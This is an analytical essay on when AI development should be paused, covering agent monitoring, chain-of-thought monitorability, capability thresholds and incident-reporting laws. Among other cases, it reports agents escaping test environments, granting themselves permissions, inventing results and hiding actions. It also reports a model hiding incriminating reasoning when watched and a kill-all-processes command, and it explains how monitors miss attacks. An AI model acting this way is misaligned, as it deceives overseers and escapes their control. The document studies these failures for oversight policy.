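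In one of the missed cases, the model's commands began to hang, and it then issued one that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that part of the system. The command timed out and did nothing, so the incident would be minor if severity were judged by actual damage, but it might not be if severity were judged by what the model attempted.

The March system's record on false alarms is more encouraging. Over five months it monitored tens of millions of coding sessions and rated none at the highest severity level, so a pause that required that level would not have interrupted any work. At the 95 per cent confidence level, this record is still compatible with a true rate of up to about seven such alarms a year. It also can't be used to estimate the detection rate, because a monitor that never reported the highest level, even when it should, would have the same record.

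Differences in the number of flags between models are hard to interpret for a similar reason. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, meaning that the model more reliably does what its developers intend. But the number of flags depends on the monitor as well:

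flags for real misbehaviour = number of real cases × detection rate

If Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80 per cent of cases, there would be 80 flags. Astra would receive 40 if it misbehaved half as often at the same detection rate, or if it misbehaved just as often and the monitor caught only 40 per cent. The flags alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but other tests also support OpenAI's view that Astra is better aligned, so the first may well be.

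Outside evaluators have examined parts of both OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its researchers, David Rein, had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. Rein found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 describes many of these systems, and METR concluded that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the report's main claims.

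In June, METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR reasons that a company able to detect these tendencies would probably also detect more dangerous ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, so the inference is weaker if the dangerous tendencies are harder to see, as they would be in a model that can conceal its intentions well.

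### Reasoning that a model hides or leaves out

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than Sol. The AI newsletter Transformer reports that Astra can manipulate its written reasoning to hide incriminating information, and seems more likely to do so when it suspects it is being watched. In one test, researchers told models to answer a question while writing reasoning about something else, and only Astra succeeded. OpenAI acknowledges that this ability "reduces the trustworthiness" of written reasoning as evidence of alignment. Astra also appears to write less of its reasoning, according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

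OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. The first is solving problems without writing out the steps, which leaves less for the monitor to read. This ability grew as models became better at predicting text, and with some changes in their architecture. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which can make it misleading. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could both increase this ability. The researchers call their measures of these abilities imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

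*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper whose endorsers include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had warned that the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning might be fragile. It asks developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability and recommends using monitoring alongside other safety methods. Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability and that it has no good substitute at present.

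Training can make the problem worse, because a model penalised whenever its reasoning looks bad may learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway. METR therefore welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought. The same pressure could return indirectly if a trigger caused costly pauses and the company chose its next model partly for setting off fewer alarms. That choice would favour models that are better at avoiding the monitor as well as models that behave better.

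Probes can help where the written reasoning is missing or misleading, because they do not rely on the model's account of itself. But they need training examples, and may miss types of misbehaviour that the examples do not include. At a strict threshold, Gao's probe missed every dangerous case. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", as quoted by Henry. These behaviours include long chains of reasoning and the actions of agents in complex environments, which a monitor for runaway agents would have to handle.

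For these reasons OpenAI describes alignment as the primary way to prevent misbehaviour, and the rapid detection and containment of misaligned actions as a second layer of defence. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines monitoring with fixed tests and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

### The company as its own judge

The company that trains the model also sets the monitor's threshold, grades the alerts and decides which were false alarms. It has a commercial reason to be lenient, since a pause delays its products. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic, citing its own risk report, argued that it did not need to pause as long as its existing measures held. Both positions may have been reasonable, but outsiders had no common measurement for comparing them.

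In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Outsiders can learn from such reports what went wrong, but they cannot calculate a detection rate from them because the company selected the cases. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in the monitoring system as it had existed on 21 July.

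### Turning a company alert into an outside trigger

An outside authority could use these alerts only if each severity level meant the same thing at every company. A shared scale would work best if it described specific acts, such as using a credential nobody gave the agent, connecting to a forbidden machine or disabling a monitor. It would also have to state whether a failed attempt counts as much as a successful one. OpenAI's missed kill command would be a useful test of the wording.

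A third party would then have to test each monitor on the same cases. METR's exercise at Anthropic produced material for such tests, including records of agents carrying out covert attacks. The tester should keep the cases secret, so that companies cannot tune their monitors to them, and should use the same threshold as in live operation. A monitor that caught 100 out of 100 test attacks could still miss as many as 3 per cent of attacks of that type. The tester would have to repeat the work for each major model, because a monitor may catch a smaller share of attacks by Astra than by Sol.

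Probes are harder to test this way because they need activations as well as text. The tester could get activations by running a recorded attack through the company's own model, but these may differ from the activations produced when a model initiates an attack itself. A more realistic test would induce the company's model to misbehave in a closed environment, which would require much deeper access.

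Companies would also have to publish their false-alarm rates in a common unit, such as false alarms per million agent sessions, along with the number of sessions they monitor. The authority could then estimate how many needless pauses would occur each year if alarms at a given severity level triggered a pause. Since company staff decide which alarms are false, an outside auditor would need to recheck a random sample of the alarms they dismissed.

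Without a minimum level of monitoring coverage, such a trigger would penalise careful companies, because a developer that monitored all its agents would report more alerts, and face more pauses, than one that monitored a tenth of them. The authority could therefore make this minimum a condition of running the most capable models and treat an interruption in monitoring as an alarm. OpenAI similarly designed Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room fails.

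## Capability scores and the speed of AI research

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would rise over time, but companies would need adequate safeguards before each increase. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Such a limit would halt the training of stronger models, whereas alarms on traffic, copying or agents' behaviour would stop systems that are already running.

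The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

### How perplexity works

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Perplexity scores those predictions on text that the model has not seen:

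perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "the cat sat", each word is one token, and the model gave the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice between four equally likely words. A better model might have given the words 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, for a perplexity of about 2.5, and a model that predicted every word perfectly would have a perplexity of 1.

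Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. In the example it is ln 4, or 1.39. OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and a model that OpenAI had not released by November reached 0.732. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's loss is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the unreleased model's to choosing among 2.1.

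Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the plan's core commitment, which is that developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Unlike a 15-minute trading halt, this pause would last until someone solved a research problem.

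There may be little time to agree on a threshold. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months at the faster rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the slower one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the company changed how it divides text into tokens during the period covered.

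Perplexity has advantages over ordinary tests of ability, which go out of date. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent, but scores much above 93 per cent are out of reach because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. A threshold set near the top of such a test soon stops distinguishing between models. Perplexity has kept falling for four years, and a developer can measure it before a model goes on to reinforcement learning.

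### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The measure leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reproduces the figures behind this objection:

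| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning.

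The scores in the table come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. The index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty, so models that took different tests can be placed on the same scale. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the research group that created the index, explains that Anthropic's version relies on hundreds of mostly internal tests and is not directly comparable with the public one. A regulator could not recalculate the scores without access to those internal tests.

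The loss figures are not comparable between companies either. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237 and Astra has a loss of 0.761, but this gap doesn't show which model predicts better because the companies use different test text and divide it into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/4. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would appear closer to a shared per-token limit. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would remove that distortion, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*,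 2026).

Gaming is harder to fix. Companies usually have a reason to inflate their test scores, but a limit would give them a reason to lower them. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately crude example: a model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on any text containing a Z would be infinite. An auditor would notice that, but Kaplan lists subtler options, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) falls at the end of training, or training towards a different objective. Some of these would not be cheating, because companies have legitimate reasons to try new objectives. They would also cost a company almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss. To make a finished model score badly on a broad capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

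A cap on pretraining could also push companies to take a smaller model and apply far more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this more dangerous, because a flaw in one of thousands of training tasks can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining behaved better, with the score for misaligned behaviour falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, and may have behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Stronger pretraining may also have a safety drawback, because OpenAI found that models become harder to monitor through their reasoning as their pretraining improves.

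Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and still favour a cap, though they rank it below other ways of slowing development. Their main worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the pause, so a company that broke the limit, or waited for it to rise, could catch up very quickly. They also find it plausible that existing pretrained models could become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone, in which case the cap would come too late for its main purpose.

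### The 10²⁶ threshold

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead use 10²⁶ training operations to mark the models that carry extra safety obligations. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. An automatic stop at 10²⁶ operations would therefore not have stopped most of these models. A reply to backslashN points out that the strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

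Since June, Anthropic has asked for a compliance threshold of 10²⁵ operations. That would cover more models, but perhaps not for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Kaplan thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run. Each reduction in the threshold would also cover more ordinary training runs and so cause more needless pauses.

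This is a serious problem for the hardware counters that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, and it also weakens international agreements. backslashN observes that plans to monitor large clusters rely on the assumption that smaller, unmonitored ones can't train dangerous models. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it to run experiments and produce training data. Limiting a company's total research computing might therefore work better than limiting each run, although it would rely on the company to say what counts as research.

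### METR's task-length measure

METR's time horizon can be measured without access to pretraining. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that pace, the longest horizon would pass a 40-hour working week in about two months.

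METR publishes readings when it has tested particular models, so there is no daily series. The readings are also imprecise, because long tasks take a lot of skilled work to prepare. Having one person do each of 20 40-hour tasks once would take 800 hours. If a model completed 10 of those 20 tasks, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent, so the result could not reliably show whether the model was above or below a 50 per cent threshold.

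People also disagree about what the measure captures. The 2025 forum essay *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, while its long ones also demand specialist knowledge. If so, the horizon could rise because of better knowledge of machine learning, with no improvement in sustained work. This matters less for a trigger aimed at AI research, since knowledge of machine learning is part of the ability such a trigger is meant to track.

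### How much research AI does

Most of these proposals address the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. The most direct signal would be the share of AI research that AI already performs. Lorica argues that this share deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

Only the AI companies can measure how much AI contributes to their own research, and each uses its own method. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of the tasks handed to them that would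 take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its AI research and development work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that staff chose to delegate, so no single threshold could apply to both. Both companies published their figures voluntarily, in occasional posts.

OpenAI's average also depends on the mix of tasks. Its agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models. The average would be 52 per cent if staff delegated the two kinds of work equally and 68 per cent if four fifths of the tasks were monitoring, with no change in what the agents could do. A company near a threshold could therefore lower its average by giving its agents harder tasks. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog suggested that outsiders write the survey they would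 like companies to give their researchers, which would at least make the answers comparable.

Even an accurate share would not give the speed of research. If the AI's part takes no time at all and people do the rest at their old pace, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − share done by AI)

Automating 26 per cent of research work gives a speed-up of 1.35, and automating 90 per cent gives 10. Near full automation, a small error in the measured share produces a large error in the estimated speed-up. A reading of 95 per cent, plus or minus three points, could mean anything from 12.5 to 50 times the old pace. Real research would speed up less, because experiments need time on chips, but the reading would still be least informative near full automation, when a pause would matter most.

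### California's cap and Anthropic's waiting period

On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement and shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) gives the definition of recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which an AI model can design its own successor without human input. Its account of the plan includes no measurement or threshold. Read literally, the definition would also be easy to avoid, because a company could have one person approve each step. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, so lawmakers could still add a numerical threshold.

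After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models, according to its chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This trigger does not require an estimate of how much research AI performs, because the end of a training run is easy to observe, but somebody must decide whether the model advances the frontier. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days hopelessly short. The wait does give evaluators a fixed period to examine a model before it speeds up work on its successor.

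### An automatic stop or a review

An operation count and a pretraining loss both come from the training run, so software could monitor them and halt the run if either crossed its limit. To measure loss, the software would test the partly trained model every few hours on text that an outside body had chosen and kept secret, which would make it harder for a company to train a model to do badly on that text. The loss limit would have to allow for the drop that usually comes when the learning rate falls at the end of training. A needless stop would do fairly little harm, since developers save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one.

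Such a stop is technically feasible, but it would enforce a ceiling and could not detect an emergency. Crossing 0.70 would be a reason for caution only because people had agreed beforehand to treat it as one. The stop would also not limit reinforcement learning on existing models, and the figures for GPT-4o and o3 show how much such training can add.

METR's horizon and the companies' research shares are too infrequent and too uncertain to trigger a pause without human judgement. They are better suited to prompting a review, which is how company safety frameworks already use capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers specify in advance which abilities they would consider intolerable and link test results to decisions about development and release. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned that such commitments depend on accurate evaluations, and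 judged that evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

Kaplan's own proposal would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to this arrangement. Early access matters because a review that waited for public release would have examined a weaker model than the one Anthropic had internally. In August Anthropic already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, and by November its strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the capability index, compared with Fable's 179.4.

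## Mandatory incident reports

Incident reports are more direct evidence of a problem than readings from chips, networks and capability tests, because somebody has already examined an event and judged it dangerous. California has required developers of the largest models to file them since 1 January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. A pause could in principle start when a regulator receives one very severe report, or several similar ones within a month. Neither state has such a rule, and the reports would usually arrive much later than telemetry.

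### From an event to a decision

California's law, SB 53, limits the time for only part of the process:

| Stage | What happens | Time limit under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The developer's staff notice an event and connect it to their model | None |
| Internal review and filing | They decide whether it meets the legal definition, and submit a report | 15 days from discovery |
| Reading | An official at the state's Office of Emergency Services reviews the report | None |
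| Decision | Somebody decides whether to act | None |

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the office to review developers' reports but sets no deadline. It also gives the office no power to halt anything. Perez finds the same in other US states, whose AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose.

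A developer can take longer to recognise an incident than to report it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* dates the start of the July 2026 incident to 9 July, and reports that at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Counted from that realisation, a 72-hour reporting limit would have expired on 19 July at the earliest, and a 15-day limit on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI told the public. Even a one-hour limit would have been too late to help stop the attack, because OpenAI traced it to its agents four days after Hugging Face had stopped it.

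It is also hard for outsiders to establish when a company became aware of an incident, which a regulator would need to know to enforce a reporting deadline. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, OpenAI gave a group of investigators access to its records, but they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew and when.

California's 15 days start when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident". A company could argue that this happens only when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the definition. On that reading, a slow internal review would postpone the deadline. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves less room for this argument, because its 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Both states let developers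 amend a report later, so they can file before they fully understand the event.

The report can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. They don't ask for a severity level or whether the activity is still going on. An official would usually have to contact the company before knowing what to pause.

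### Deadlines for AI and for cybersecurity

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply, gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Act sets similar deadlines for high-risk AI systems, with a general limit of 15 days.

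In the US Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July that would also let the government order a shutdown, proposes 15 days. Cybersecurity rules are often faster:

| Rule | Status | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | The developer discovers the incident |
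| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | The developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | 15 days | The company becomes aware of the incident |
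| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | In force | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident |
| US rule for banks' computer incidents | In force | 36 hours | The bank determines that a serious incident has occurred |

The EU's cybersecurity directive can require a warning within a day because the warning needs very little content. The organisation adds an initial assessment by the third day and normally a final report within a month. AI laws could also require reports in stages, and California and New York have already taken a step towards this by allowing reports to be amended. But every deadline in the table starts when somebody becomes aware of an incident or makes a judgement about it, so none of them would shorten the time it takes to notice the incident, which depends on monitoring.

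### What counts as an incident

New York's amended act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
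4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

California also has four categories, which are similar. The first three apply only after harm has happened, so reports under them can't give advance warning of it. If a thief copied the weights of a company's best model, neither state would require a report under the first category until somebody was hurt.

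Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told Mission Local that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Institute for Law & AI agrees that three of the categories in California's definition did not apply, and considers it possible but far from clear that the fourth did. New York's fourth category would probably raise the same doubt. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches requires no death or injury, and would fit such an attack better.

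Both states require incident reports only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 were below that threshold, so an incident involving only those models would not have to be reported in either state, though California encourages developers to report it.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thinks the change could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find the monitoring harder to afford. The requirement would address the recognition of incidents, which the current law leaves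 to the company.

### How many incidents there are

The number of reports developers have filed under these laws is not public. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's page for tracking these summaries, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists none so far. New York's first is due in 2028. The summaries will contain only anonymised totals. The public can't obtain individual reports through records requests, and even the versions sent to California's legislators may omit trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

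Incidents appear to be common under a broader definition. In a May 2026 report, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. For example, agents left a test environment, gave themselves extra permissions, invented results or hid what they had done. California would probably not require reports of many of these incidents, because they hurt nobody and did not clearly raise the risk of a catastrophe.

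OpenAI alone has had more than 80 losses of control during testing, according to a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) attributes the figure to company officials. METR counted 44 incidents at four companies, including OpenAI, but the difference does not show that the problem is getting worse, because METR and OpenAI may have counted different things over different periods. A trigger based on the number of reports would first need a single definition of an incident.

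### How often an incident leads to a stop

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to study what happens once an incident is under way. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents by what had stopped the system, if anything. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance. Excluding cases where AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213 incidents. In 972 of them, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

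| Type of system | Incidents | Share with a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that only return an output | 883 | 18% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 23% |
| Agents | 120 | 32% |

The higher stop rate for agents may reflect greater caution about autonomous machines or greater danger from them, and Perez's data can't distinguish the two. The agent category includes self-driving cars and patrol robots, and two thirds of its incidents involved physical harm, so its stop rate may be a poor guide to software agents in a data centre. The two models also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

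Government agencies ordered 58 of the 241 stops, so they intervened this way in under 5 per cent of all incidents. In another 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. The database probably understates successful stops, since a system halted quietly before it does harm may never appear there. It also relies on public accounts instead of compulsory filings, so the study does not measure how officials respond to mandatory reports. Still, the study gives little reason to expect that information alone will lead to a decision.

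### Reports as a trigger

A single report of a severe incident could automatically open a review. The regulator would have a fixed time to read the report, question the company and decide on further measures. A false alarm would take up only some staff time, so the threshold could be low. Pausing the whole service on the same evidence would be harder to justify, because the report may describe something that ended two weeks ago.

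Several similar reports could reveal a fault that no company would recognise from its own incident alone, such as a flaw in software that they all use. But a rise in the total number of reports is weak evidence of such a fault. Suppose developers file an average of two reports a month, independently of one another, and six or more in a month trigger an alarm. Chance alone would then cause a false alarm about once in five years. If a well-publicised incident made staff more alert and doubled the reporting rate, false alarms would occur about every five months, even though AI systems had become no more dangerous.

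Counting reports that share a feature works better. Suppose the same reports divide evenly among ten software components, and three reports about one component in a month trigger an alarm. False alarms would occur about once in seven years across all ten components, or about once a year if reporting doubled. The alarm would also show which component to examine. However, the state forms have no field for the component involved, and the company may not know the cause when it files. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to find out, for example, whether a particular training run had rewarded the behaviour. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

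Attaching a pause to reports would also give companies a reason not to file them. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a report led to a day-long pause costing $24 million, the company would lose far less by not reporting, even if it was certain to be caught. The proposed federal fine of up to $2 million a day could exceed the cost of that pause after 12 days. Officials setting the fine would also have to consider whether the company had disclosed the violation voluntarily.

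A company's disclosures can also be used against it in court. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the attorney general cites the company's own count of loss-of-control incidents, so lawyers at other companies may advise them to keep such counts vague or not to keep them at all. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents, so greater openness might have helped the company's case. OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and an independent one, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has.

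In California, members of the public can file incident reports, so someone who wanted to interrupt a company's service could submit dozens of false ones in an afternoon. The state office that receives these reports can choose whether to review them, which keeps it from being overwhelmed. A trigger that counted only developers' reports would avoid this kind of spoofing, but each developer would then control the signal that could pause its own systems.

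### Near misses and severity codes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an agent that obtains a stolen password and fails to use it. Near misses are more frequent than disasters, and people can report them before anyone is hurt. In US aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses to NASA instead of the regulator. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the lessons. The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

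A similar scheme for AI would need a body that receives the reports but doesn't fine companies, and a promise that regulators would not use the reports as evidence. The promise would make it harder to punish negligence, which is why the aviation scheme has exceptions. The scheme also couldn't let a single near-miss report trigger an automatic pause, since that would again give companies a reason to stay silent. The reports could still help set thresholds for other signals.

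Reports, like monitoring alerts, would need a severity scale that all companies share. The nuclear industry's International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale runs from 0 to 7. It counts failed safety measures as well as harm to people and the environment, so an event that hurt nobody can still reach level 3. An equivalent AI scale could give a high rating to an event in which an agent got past every barrier but happened to do no harm. SB 53's first three categories would not cover such an event.

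Perez's study illustrates why such a scale should describe specific acts. The two language models followed the same written instructions but agreed in only about 60 per cent of cases on whether a stop had been feasible. If a code required a similar judgement, raters would often disagree about whether an event crossed a threshold. It is easier to agree on whether an agent is still running. If it is, a rule could require the company to suspend the agent as soon as the report is filed, without waiting for an official to read it.

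## Cyberattack surges, disease outbreaks and other harm in the world

Hospitals, network operators and security firms already count emergency room visits for fever, servers under attack and other signs of harm. An authority could build a trigger from these figures without access to any AI developer's systems. Incident reports depend on a developer noticing a problem and disclosing it, but no developer could hide a rise in these figures by editing its own logs. The figures also measure harm itself, whereas heavy chip use or a high test score only suggests that harm might follow.

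Harm can be counted only after it has begun, and the count seldom shows whether AI caused it. Legal thresholds stated in deaths or dollars have the same drawbacks.

### Where data on cyberattacks comes from

A honeypot is a decoy server that looks valuable to an intruder but has no real users, so almost any contact with it is suspicious. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes honeypots that the security company VulnCheck set up in seven countries. They ran OpenEMR, a free system for medical records. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR on 8 November 2026. The first attacks came the next day, and by 27 November the honeypots had recorded 1,053 attacks.

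That signal is fast, but the total is a poor measure of the scale of the threat. The attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, and 637 of the attacks occurred in one spike on 17 November. A few busy intruders would have set off an alarm set at 500 attacks a day. Baines describes their tools as purpose-built or AI-built but does not say which.

Decoys also miss many exploited flaws. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of software flaws, uses data from decoys across the internet. These have recorded attacks on only a quarter of the flaws known to be exploited, including 45 per cent of those in network devices and 2 per cent of those in operating systems.

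Network scanning data comes from working machines as well as decoys. Attackers usually probe many addresses to find vulnerable servers, and sensors can log each probe. The security company CrowdSec receives more than 40 million signals a day from 500,000 servers. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports that attacks on 36 per cent of 332 exploited flaws began within a day of publication. But scanning never stops, so a new campaign has to be very large to change the total.

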